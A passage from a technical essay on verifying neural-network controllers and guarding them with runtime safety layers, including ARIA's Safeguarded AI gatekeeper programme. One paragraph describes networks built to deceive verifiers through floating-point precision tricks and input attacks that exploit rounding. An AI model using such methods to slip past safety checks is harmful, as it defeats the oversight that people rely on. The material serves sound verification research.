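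The requirement does not hold in four of the 12 problems, and for those "solved" means only that the tool computed a reachable set. CLIPPER proved the requirement in six of the other eight problems, and CORA in five. CLIPPER, too, failed on the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft. It was far faster than the mixed-integer tools, taking 79 seconds on the steered vehicle where they took 3,941 and 16,348, but CORA took only 13. CLIPPER outputs its sets as axis-aligned boxes, which fit poorly when the vehicle turns.

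The experiment also replaced each plant's differential equations with a step formula, x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))δ, where f gives the rate of change of the closed loop and δ is the length of a step. This approximation covers only the discrete time steps, and it can change whether a requirement holds. Of the four requirements that fail in this setting, the competition tools had proved three for the original continuous plants. The ten out of 12 is a good result for the algorithm, but it doesn't carry over to the physical systems the equations describe.

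These problems barely test CLIPPER's ability to choose between splitting neurons and splitting states, because it never chose a neuron. The plants caused most of the error, and the controllers were too small to add much. Larger networks may cause a greater share of it.

### The distance to deployed policies

None of the competition's controllers has more than 1,000 neurons or 12 inputs. The VerticalCAS networks have nine outputs, one score for each possible piece of advice, and no other controller has more than six. One of the larger controllers with a proof steadies a cart on a spring and has three hidden layers of 100 neurons and about 21,000 weights. The network for spacecraft docking has about 68,000 weights. Akinwande and colleagues state that current tools do not handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

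Networks verified in isolation can be much larger. Two image-recognition benchmarks in the 2026 contest contain 400 questions about networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. α,β-CROWN left 209 questions unanswered in the whole main track, so it answered at least 191 of these 400. The contest also includes VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Formal analysis can therefore answer at least some questions about networks with millions of weights, and the view that they are generally too large for it is out of date.

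Those questions are narrow, however. A typical one is whether a photograph keeps its label when each pixel can change by a barely visible amount. In some of the VGG-16 questions, only one pixel can change. In such a small neighbourhood, most neurons stay either active or inactive, so most of the network behaves like a linear function. A controller has to be safe over a whole operating region, where many more neurons can switch.

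The contest's control problems are correspondingly small. One benchmark tests whether a neural safety certificate is valid throughout a bounded state space. Its networks, which have the plant and policy built in, have 1,000 to 4,000 weights and two to six state variables. Another benchmark concerns the stability of a quadrotor flying in two dimensions, and its network has 275 weights.

If a policy in a closed loop acts ten times a second, a proof covering one minute must account for 600 passes through the network, each of which can add error. A safety certificate avoids this build-up, but someone has to find one first.

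Formal verification can work on opaque learned controllers if they are small enough. For policies with a few hundred neurons and a handful of state variables, tools have produced proofs in seconds without anyone having to interpret a single neuron. Verification currently fails for a policy with a billion weights because it requires too much computation. Better algorithms or networks that are easier to verify could change that without any new access.

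### Training a network to be easier to verify

The two navigation controllers in the table steer the same robot past the same obstacle to the same goal. Both have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. CORA took 412 seconds on the first and 2.3 seconds on the second. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 640 parts for the first and 25 for the second. JuliaReach and immrax proved only the second safe.

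The difference comes from how the controllers were trained. Developers trained the first on individual states, as is usual. For the second, they replaced each state with a small set of states around it and based the weight updates on the network's output for the whole set. This favours networks whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, which gives tighter bounds. In effect, the developers ran part of the verifier's calculation thousands of times during training and adjusted the weights to tighten the result.

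Training a controller to be robust to small changes does not guarantee that it is safe, so it still needs a proof. The benchmarks also include two controllers for a double pendulum, called "less robust" and "more robust". The "more robust" controller violates its requirement, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a violation within six seconds. Its requirement is stricter than the other controller's, so the comparison does not show that robust training harms safety.

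Ladner and colleagues give figures for image classifiers that suggest the drawbacks of training for provable robustness. All the networks were trained this way, and α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The table covers CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. "Provably correct" means that the network labels an image correctly and would still do so if each pixel changed by any amount within the stated limit.

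| Network | Limit per pixel | Correct | Provably correct | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wider | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Training against larger changes made the networks easier to analyse but lowered their ordinary accuracy by more than 26 percentage points. With the smaller limit, the wider network recognised more images than the narrower one, but the share of provably correct images fell by about six percentage points while the share of timeouts rose by about eight. Many of the images without a proof may therefore be ones that the wider network handles correctly, but an engineer who needs a proof would still have to choose the less accurate network.

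These are image classifiers, and the trade-off may be milder for controllers. A controller with a few inputs has a simpler task, and a smooth response to small changes is often desirable in a vehicle anyway. Sasaki and colleagues report no measure of the two navigation controllers' performance other than safety, so their results cannot confirm whether the trade-off is milder.

The developer of a policy can train it for verifiability from the start. A buyer who receives finished weights can analyse them but cannot make them easier to analyse without changing the policy. The buyer could train a smaller network to imitate the original, but the proof would cover only the smaller network, so the buyer would have to deploy that one instead.

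## When parts of the real system have no faithful model

Even a verifier that can read every weight of a controller proves properties only of a model of the closed loop. The real system can differ from that model in when the controller acts, how its computer rounds numbers, how the plant moves and what the cameras show. Any of these differences can keep a correct proof from applying to the real machine.

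### Timing

In a benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues report, a neural controller has to pull a tilted pendulum back towards upright. The pendulum starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, and its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach modelled a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and all three proved that it meets this requirement. immrax modelled the same network as reacting continuously and found a violation. In its model, a pendulum that started at the largest allowed angle and speed was still more than 1 radian from upright after half a second. The results differ because the tools analysed different closed loops, not because any of them made a mistake.

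The running example shows how this can happen. Its discrete plant, x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u(k), describes a state that changes at the rate u while the controller holds each command for 0.5 time units. Starting at 2, the state falls to 1 after the first command and to 0.5 after the second, when one time unit has passed. If the controller reacts continuously, the state follows dx/dt = −x and falls only to 0.74 in the same time. A requirement that the state be below 0.6 after one time unit therefore holds with held commands but fails with continuous control. The state falls faster with held commands because each is based on an earlier, larger state.

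Holding a command for too long is dangerous. If the computer is busy and the first command, −2, stays in force for 1.25 time units, the state falls from 2 to an unsafe −0.5.

A proof can allow for uncertain timing. A command held for a time h takes the state from x to (1 − h)x, which is never negative if x starts non-negative and h is at most 1. The example is therefore safe however the updates are timed, as long as no gap between them exceeds 1. Someone still has to guarantee that limit, which depends on the processor and the other programs running on it, and the network's weights contain no information about either.

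### Floating-point arithmetic

Most verifiers bound the output a network would produce in exact real arithmetic. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds after each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, so the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once.

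Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or the order of the arithmetic. One classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the ten verifier set-ups they tested, including several from the CROWN family, was practically sound, and all failed to detect the behaviour that depended on precision.

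These networks were designed to deceive, whereas the rounding errors in an ordinary network are usually so tiny that a small safety margin covers them. But an attacker may not need to design the network. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) also describes an attacker who can only choose the inputs to a fixed network, and warns that a verifier that ignores floating-point errors offers no guarantee against such inputs.

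Szász and colleagues describe what a practically sound verifier would probably need, though they do not offer one. The deployed system would have to perform its operations in a fixed order, and the verifier would have to follow the same order, precision and rounding rules. Whoever builds the verifier would therefore need to know the system's hardware and software libraries as well as the weights. Running the deployed software on every rounded input, as Jia and Rinard did, avoids the problem, but only for networks with few inputs.

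### Errors in the plant's equations

No equation describes a car or an aircraft exactly, so researchers usually treat the model's error as a disturbance. Akinwande and colleagues use a definition of closed loops with neural controllers in which the plant's rate of change includes an extra term that can take any value in a given set at every step. A proof then covers every real plant whose error stays within that set.

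For example, suppose a worn motor delivers only 90% of each command in the continuous running example, whose model is dx/dt = u + w with u = −x. The real rate of change is then −0.9x + w, which equals −x + 0.1x + w. While the state is between −0.3 and 2, the extra term 0.1x is at most 0.2 in size. A disturbance w of up to 0.1 brings the total error to at most 0.3, and with any such error the state stays between −0.3 and 2. A proof with an error bound of 0.3 therefore covers the worn motor without a model of the wear.

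If the real error exceeds the bound, the proof no longer applies. For example, a steady disturbance of −0.7 takes the state from 1 to the unsafe states in about 2.1 time units. Engineers cannot avoid this by choosing a very large bound, because any bound above 0.5 allows a disturbance that makes this loop unsafe.

The benchmarks for neural controllers make little allowance for such errors. In the vehicle model that Sasaki and colleagues call a unicycle, the error in acceleration is at most 0.0001. If the units are metres and seconds, a 1% slope changes a car's acceleration by about a thousand times as much. The pendulum model has no friction and sets gravity to 1 instead of 9.81. These benchmarks are fine for comparing tools, but an engineer could not use the proofs for a physical vehicle or pendulum.

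*Conformance checking* tests whether a bound fits the real plant. Engineers record runs of the plant and check whether the model could have produced each one under some allowed disturbance. In the example, they would compare the measured rate of change with the command, allowing for sensor noise. If the two always differ by less than 0.1, the runs conform to a model with that bound, but a single difference of 0.15 would show that the bound is too small.

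Recordings cannot prove that the bound always holds, because the physical plant is a black box. If 1,000 independent runs stay within the bound, engineers can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of runs under the same conditions will violate it. If the model is also proven safe, they can say with the same confidence that at most 0.3% of runs will be unsafe. Engineers could reach the same figure by running the complete system 1,000 times without a failure. But with a model, they can reuse recordings of the plant when the controller changes, as long as the new controller keeps the plant in similar states. They can also use physics to limit the error where nobody has measured it, since a motor, for instance, cannot exceed its maximum torque.

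### What a camera shows

A radar returns a few numbers, and a model can add a bounded error to each. A camera returns thousands of numbers, and no known equation predicts the image from the vehicle's state. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) gives this as one reason direct formal verification of such controllers was impractical. Nearly all possible images look like noise, so a verifier that allowed every image would probably find some that make the controller steer off the road.

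Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a neural network that draws images. Their controller steers a taxiing aircraft at 5 metres per second, using a camera on the wing. A network estimates from each greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle. The study proceeded as follows:

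1. Collect 10,000 images from a flight simulator, covering different positions and headings along 200 metres of one runway.
2. Train a *generative adversarial network* to draw the image for a given position and heading. Such a network learns by trying to fool a second network, which tries to tell its images from the originals. Two additional inputs, called *latent variables*, account for other differences, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible.
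3. Train a smaller network to imitate the generator, because the original was unsuitable for most verification tools.
4. Connect the small generator to the controller. The result is a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.
5. Divide the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bound the steering angle in each, and search the cells.

The search proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from nearly every position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. If the aircraft starts within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the right heading, it settles near the centre line within 16 seconds.

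The guarantee covers only images that the small generator can produce, so Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. The largest mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge. This check is useful, but it compares the generator only with its own training data. If none of the 10,000 training images shows rain or a parked truck, the check cannot detect that the generator never produces such images.

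Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reduced the over-approximation in this method in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. They added the plant to the combined network to keep state and command together, and joined several time steps before sorting the result back into cells. After the taxiing aircraft had settled, the computed set covered 240 cells instead of 661.

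They also studied a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle up to 60 metres ahead, at speeds of up to 30 metres per second. The controller receives images of 32 by 32 pixels 20 times a second. With a grid of 100 by 100 cells, analysing one step at a time proved no cell safe, even where the car is far away and almost stationary. A car in the slowest cells moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step, while a cell is 60 centimetres long. Once the computed set touches the next cell, the method counts that whole cell as reachable, so after enough steps the set extends to the obstacle. Analysing three steps together proved 2,669 cells safe.

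Slowing the controller to five updates a second made it easier to verify but slightly more dangerous. The share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, while the number of unsafe cells rose by 4.4%.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, have since settled every cell of the greyscale problem, largely by also working backwards from collisions. For colour images they trained a new generator, called a *world model*, whose latent variables, unlike those of the earlier generators, directly represent physical conditions such as lighting. Researchers can therefore specify the range of conditions a proof covers.

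| Images | Study | Safe cells | Unsafe cells | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, adversarial network | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale, adversarial network | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

In most of the unsafe cells, no controller could stop the car in time. At full braking, the modelled car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so stopping from a speed v takes v²/15.86 metres. The obstacle is closer than that in about 32% of the grid.

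The complete greyscale result is an impressive computation, but its images are poor. The generator scored 0.449 against new camera frames on a measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. It reproduces the average brightness of a scene but loses its structure. The colour world model scored 0.823 with less than a hundredth of the earlier colour generator's weights. Even so, Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee links their model to the camera it replaces. The camera images in these experiments also come from a driving simulator.

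*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) makes verification easier by drawing exactly one image for each state. The proof then doesn't cover changes in light and weather unless they are part of the state.

### Robots that follow written instructions

A *vision-language-action* policy is a neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs a robot's movements. To verify one, an engineer would need a precise requirement and a precise set of inputs, and both are hard to write down.

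Manganaris and colleagues describe temporal-logic requirements for robots, in which a *labelling function* determines which simple statements are true in each state. In their example, a robot must keep returning to two offices, eventually visit the break room and never enter the conference room while that room is busy. On a floor plan, the labelling function only has to look up which room the robot is in. For "the cup is in the sink", someone has to define which arrangements of shapes count as a cup in a sink. "Do not hurt anyone" would require a model of people and of how they get hurt.

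Manganaris and colleagues argue that such formulas describe complicated tasks more precisely than rewards or demonstrations do. This is true once the simple statements have exact meanings, but in an ordinary kitchen, defining those meanings is most of the work. An engineer can more easily write limits on the motion itself, such as requiring the gripper to move slower than 0.25 metres per second whenever a person is within a metre. This requirement does not depend on the instruction, but it needs a reliable measurement of where people are.

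The robot's inputs raise a similar problem. If it accepts only 50 fixed instructions, a verifier can treat each one separately. Free text of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10⁹⁴ combinations, too many to check separately. The images need a generator like the ones for runways and roads, but "any kitchen" is harder to express as a range of numbers than lighting is.

These policies generally rely on *attention* layers, which let a network weigh parts of its input against each other but also make verification harder. Akinwande and colleagues call efficient bounds for attention an open problem. In ten hours on a graphics processor, their braking analysis proved 120 cells with a perception network that had no attention layers and 55 with an attention network of similar size. With the benchmark's original attention network, which has 1.73 million weights, it proved only ten. That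 network was also the most accurate, with an average distance error of 17 centimetres, compared with 38 for the network that was easiest to verify.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes to extend this kind of verification to AI systems in general. A guaranteed safe system would have three components:

- a *world model*, which describes how the system's actions affect its environment;
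- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects. For cruise control, the world model consists of the equations for the two cars and the limits on braking. A system that manages a hospital or designs drugs would need a model of patients.

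The main objection is that nobody could validate such a model. A proof about the model applies to the real system only if the model allows everything relevant that the system can do. A finite number of observations cannot establish this, just as queries cannot prove a hidden controller safe. For a motor, we can rely on physics to justify the assumption, but we have no comparably reliable laws for how a patient will respond to a new drug or how the public will respond to a new policy.

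Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that draws on 163 works, warns that safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone, because errors anywhere from observation to planning can lead to unsafe decisions. Searching for a verifiable policy can make small errors in the model matter more. Suppose a warehouse model omits wet floors. Engineers who train policies for speed until one passes the verifier may end up with one that takes corners at a speed that is safe only on dry concrete.

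*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates part of this problem. It says the world model need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and the context of use. For example, an engineer does not need to model what a robot arm is packing to prove that the arm never leaves its cage. The paper also allows several world models, or a probability distribution over them, so the guarantee need not rest on a single model.

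Another approach is to learn the model and measure its error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should build models they can use for both prediction and verification, and correct those models as they interact with the environment. It points to research in which a learned model's error can be measured. But an error measured from samples supports a statistical claim about similar conditions, not a bound for every case.

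The replies are convincing for systems with a narrow task and a physical requirement, but much weaker for an AI system that acts through people. An over-approximation of human behaviour would have to allow almost any reaction, and hardly any useful system would meet its requirement under that model. A sound verifier then could not prove the requirement, as in the running example when the disturbance exceeds 0.5.

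### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest UK-funded test of these ideas began in 2024 at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, with Dalrymple as the programme's first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the budget as £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

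In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the money to tools that AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs.

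Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. As of December 2026, ARIA is accepting proposals from teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will attack each verified system.

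ARIA's stated reasons for starting with software are urgency and faster feedback. Software also largely avoids the objection about world models because, apart from the compiler and the hardware, a program's code determines what it does. Some evidence suggests that such proofs hold up outside the laboratory. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier US programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems such as a manned helicopter.

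That success concerned the security of the helicopter's software, not whether a learned policy could fly it safely. The thesis still lists power grids, transport and medical devices as later applications. For some of these, it proposes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a guarantee that covers all three together. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

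## Guarding an unverified controller with a verified safety layer

Engineers can combine an unverified main controller with a monitor and a backup, as the Safeguarded AI programme proposes for some physical systems. A separate program, the *safety layer*, checks each of the controller's commands before it reaches the plant and substitutes a simple fallback if the check fails. Because the proof allows the controller to output any command, it covers every possible controller, including one that nobody can interpret.

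### A proof that ignores the policy

In the discrete running example, a command u takes the state from x to x + 0.5u, and the state must stay above −0.5. At each step the layer receives a command from the policy and applies one rule:

- If x + 0.5u ≥ 0, send u to the plant.
- Otherwise, send −x.

Suppose x ≥ 0 at some step. If the layer accepts the command, the next state is x + 0.5u, which the check ensures is non-negative. If the layer rejects it, the next state is x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which is also non-negative. The initial states are all positive, so by induction x ≥ 0 at every step, whatever the policy does.

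If the policy with the hidden dip commands −6 at x = 1.4, the layer calculates that the next state would be 1.4 − 3 = −1.6, rejects the command and sends −1.4, which takes the state to 0.7. The layer needs only the policy's command at the current state, so it does not have to find the dip in advance.

The check is equivalent to u ≥ −2x, the test in the earlier differential dynamic logic program. Because the layer discards every command that fails the check, we don't need to show that a particular controller's commands always pass.

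### What the proof still needs

The check predicts the next state, so it needs a model of the plant, and any error in the model affects the guarantee. It also needs a reliable estimate of the current state. Suppose a sensor reports y, which differs from the true state x by at most 0.1, and the layer uses y in both the check and the fallback. An accepted command leads to a state of at least x − y, which is at least −0.1. The fallback leads to 0.5x + 0.5(x − y), which is also at least −0.1 if x is at least −0.1. The system therefore stays safe with a slightly larger invariant set, x ≥ −0.1. But if the sensor is stuck at 2 while the state is 1, the layer accepts a command of −4, and the state drops to −1.

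The fallback must work from every state that the check allows the system to enter. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. If the check tested only whether the car would still be clear of an obstacle a moment later, it could accept full throttle 20 metres away, where no fallback could prevent a crash. But the fallback only has to maintain or recover safety, not perform the policy's task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes this asymmetry the basis of the approach.

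Finally, the check must finish before the next command is due. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that layers that solve an optimisation problem at each step need another fallback in case the solver fails.

### Four kinds of safety layer

In the *Simplex architecture*, a decision module switches between two complete controllers, letting the unverified one act only while the verified one could still recover. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. The unverified controller is the human pilot, and the fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The US Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots between 2014 and July 2020.

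In the traditional Simplex design, once the fallback takes over, it stays in control. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added rules for returning control to a neural policy, which they also retrain after it issues a potentially unsafe command. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that even the fallback can be a black box if the safety layer checks its commands while the system runs. In one of their case studies, neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands to groups of F-16s, but the layer provably prevented collisions.

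A *shield* is a layer that a program constructs from a temporal-logic requirement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method in which the program combines the requirement with a coarse finite model of the environment and treats the result as a game. The shield forbids every action after which the environment could force a violation, however much later. It can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or correct the policy's choice afterwards.

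For example, suppose a tank must never hold less than 1 litre and can lose up to 1 litre a second. Its inlet valve, once shut, must stay shut for at least three seconds. A shield would forbid shutting the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres, even though the level might not fall below 1 litre until almost three seconds later. Such requirements can depend on past actions as well as the current water level. However, the finite model must allow every relevant behaviour of the real environment, and a detailed model can lead to state explosion.

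A *control barrier function* applies the barrier conditions to individual commands instead of to a finished controller. It is a function h that is non-negative on the safe set. In discrete time, the layer requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x),

where γ is a number above 0 and up to 1, and sends the command closest to the policy's that satisfies this. With h(x) = x, the condition in the running example is u ≥ −2γx. Setting γ = 1 gives the original check, while a smaller γ makes the state approach zero more slowly. The method works only if some available command satisfies the condition at every state in the set, which is hard to ensure when motors and brakes have limited strength.

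A *Hamilton–Jacobi filter* uses the reachability game's value function, which is positive wherever safety can still be guaranteed. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a common version that applies the policy's commands while the value is positive and otherwise switches to the safest available command. This lets the policy operate in every recoverable state.

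The table shows how the layers could respond if the policy commands −6 at x = 1 and the plant accepts commands from −6 to 6.

| Layer | What engineers prepare | Command sent to the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A fallback controller and the states from which it recovers | −1, from the fallback u = −x |
| Shield | A finite model and the solution of a game | Any command on the list of safe ones, such as −1 or 0 |
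| Control barrier function with γ = 1 | The function h | −2, the closest command that meets the condition |
| Hamilton–Jacobi filter | The value function and the safest command for each state | 6, which moves the state as far from danger as possible |

### Tests on an aircraft, a robot and a car

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report flights of a modified F-16 in September 2024. A human pilot took the place of the policy and deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The fallback was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The layer repeatedly predicted what would happen if the aircraft began this turn immediately, and found the smallest safety margin h along the way. It then mixed the two sets of commands:

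command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command, with λ = e^(−βh).

When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. When the margin is zero, λ is 1 and the fallback has full control. The constant β determines how early the layer intervenes.

The aircraft passed all 14 tests and stayed within its altitude and position limits, but it exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g because the real actuators were more complicated than the simple lag in the model. The layer intervened relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards a limit. A stronger intervention would have reduced this motion but left the pilot with less control. The pilot tested the layer demandingly, but these flights did not include a learned policy. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier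 Functions* (2024) had tested a related layer with a neural flight controller in a detailed simulation of the same aircraft.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex system for a wheeled robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They used Taylor models to calculate in advance where each of two simple path-following controllers can recover, which took about 100 minutes per controller. During driving, the decision module only looks up the result, which took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, out of the 50 available.

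In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres, even though the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each run. The layer looked only one step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. The physical robot violated the limit with every tested combination of fallback and curve when the layer looked that far ahead, and once strayed more than 11 metres. The results improved as the layer looked further ahead:

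| Steps ahead | Interventions | Violations | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 10 | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

Jäger and colleagues found a suitable number of steps by experiment, so the physical robot's safety depends on these tests as well as the proof. If the 70 interventions were independent and typical, they support a failure rate of at most about 4% per intervention with 95% confidence. The researchers then used a 12-step prediction with a neural policy trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. Apart from brief activations at the start and end, the layer intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. The interventions reduced performance only slightly, but three runs are too few to estimate how often the layer would fail.

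Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, modeled a car at the limit of its grip with eight state variables. This is too many for a fine grid, so they trained a neural network to approximate the value function. They call the result "uncertified", which means that the safety layer, like the policy it guards, lacks a proof of safety.

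The safety layer nevertheless worked well on a full-size car. A professional driver tried to leave a marked corridor, and the layer changed 84% of the driver's commands while the car was moving. The car's centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session. It also stayed inside when an autonomous racing controller drove, and the controller's average lap times on one course differed by 3.1% between three versions of the layer. This figure does not show how much a layer slows the car, because there was no comparison with the controller alone.

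In simulation, the layer depended heavily on an accurate estimate of the tyres' grip. With a true friction coefficient of 0.92, an error of 0.1 caused no violations, but an error of 0.2 in either direction caused violations in about 40% of runs. Even underestimating the grip can be unsafe, because the layer may then issue corrections that push the car out of the corridor.

### Caution and conflict with the policy

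A safety layer often rejects harmless commands. In the running example, it rejects any command that takes the state to −0.1, even though that state is safe and the fallback would move it back towards zero. Engineers can give the controller more freedom by proving safety for a larger set or by using more than one fallback. Jäger and colleagues' layer took over when the simulated robot was on average 0.44 metres from its path with both fallbacks available, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with each fallback alone.

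The proof does not depend on the policy, but the policy still has to work from whatever state the layer leaves it in. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) studies this problem with a robot arm that sorts blocks next to a person, takes blocks from a person's hand and feeds someone with a fork. The layer computes where the arm and the person could move, and lets the arm continue only if it can still stop or slow down in time. It brakes the arm along the planned path without steering it off that path.

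Without the layer, the policies violated the safety limits during 56% of time steps on average, and at least once in every trial. With it, they never violated the limits, and their average success rate was 80%, compared with 79% without it. A barrier-function filter, which pushes the arm away from the person, had a success rate of only 43% on the sorting task, compared with 80% for the braking layer. The filter often moved the arm into positions missing from the policy's training data, and the policy had difficulty recovering.

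Training can also reduce the conflict. *SAGE* (2026) reports that, in experiments on human–robot collaboration, a barrier-function filter reduced collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand time steps but lowered the success rate from 67.3% to 59.3%. A training method designed for use with the filter raised the success rate to 71.0% and reduced collisions to 0.5. Collisions can still occur because a filter's guarantee depends on its predictions of how people and robots move.

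A layer can also keep a system safe while preventing it from achieving anything. If the policy in the running example always commands −6, the layer replaces every command while the state is between 0 and 2. The state approaches zero and stays safe, but the policy has no influence on it. A robot may also stay stopped in front of an obstacle forever because its policy keeps trying to drive through it. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) lists this kind of deadlock as an open problem.

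### When the state is hard to measure

A safety layer doesn't always need a camera to guard a policy that uses one. Römer and colleagues' policies receive images, but their safety layer uses measured positions of nearby people and objects, with known limits on the measurement errors and on how fast those people and objects can move. The proof covers a policy with any number of inputs because the layer checks only the movements the policy proposes.

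This solution fails if no sensor can measure the relevant state with a known error. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a safety layer for vision-language-action policies. The share of runs with a collision fell from 65.6% to 27.3%, with little change in how often the robot completed its task. That is a large improvement, but a robot that still collides this often is clearly not safe.

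Some researchers instead compute the safety condition from a learned summary of the camera images. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) presents a way to make such a filter's corrections 45% smaller on average. Smaller corrections leave the policy with more control, but the filter can still let a dangerous command through if the summary omits an obstacle. Learning the plant model creates a similar weakness. The layer in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* learns both the plant and the barrier from data, and it removed every unsafe episode from a racing task without lowering the success rate. However, it relaxes its learned safety conditions when they conflict with the actuators' limits.

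### Access to the plant and the layer

With a verified safety layer, the verifier needs internal access to the plant and the layer instead of the policy. The supplier can keep the policy's weights secret, and a larger policy doesn't make the proof harder. But the verifier must be able to read the plant's equations and the code that checks commands. It must also be able to read the fallback, unless the layer checks the fallback during operation, and it needs justified limits on sensor errors.

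The verifier must also know how the components connect. If the policy can send commands directly to the motors, or use so much processor time that the check finishes late, the proof no longer applies. A buyer who receives the policy, sensors and motors as one sealed unit may have no place to insert the safety layer, even if the supplier provides a perfect model of the plant.

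## Certification and who needs access to the internals

Several parties besides the buyer might verify a sealed unit. The developer already has the weights, and a system integrator, a certifier or an outside auditor may be able to get them by contract or by law. In aviation, the company that applies for approval produces the safety evidence, and the authority reviews it.

### What a proof can replace in aircraft software

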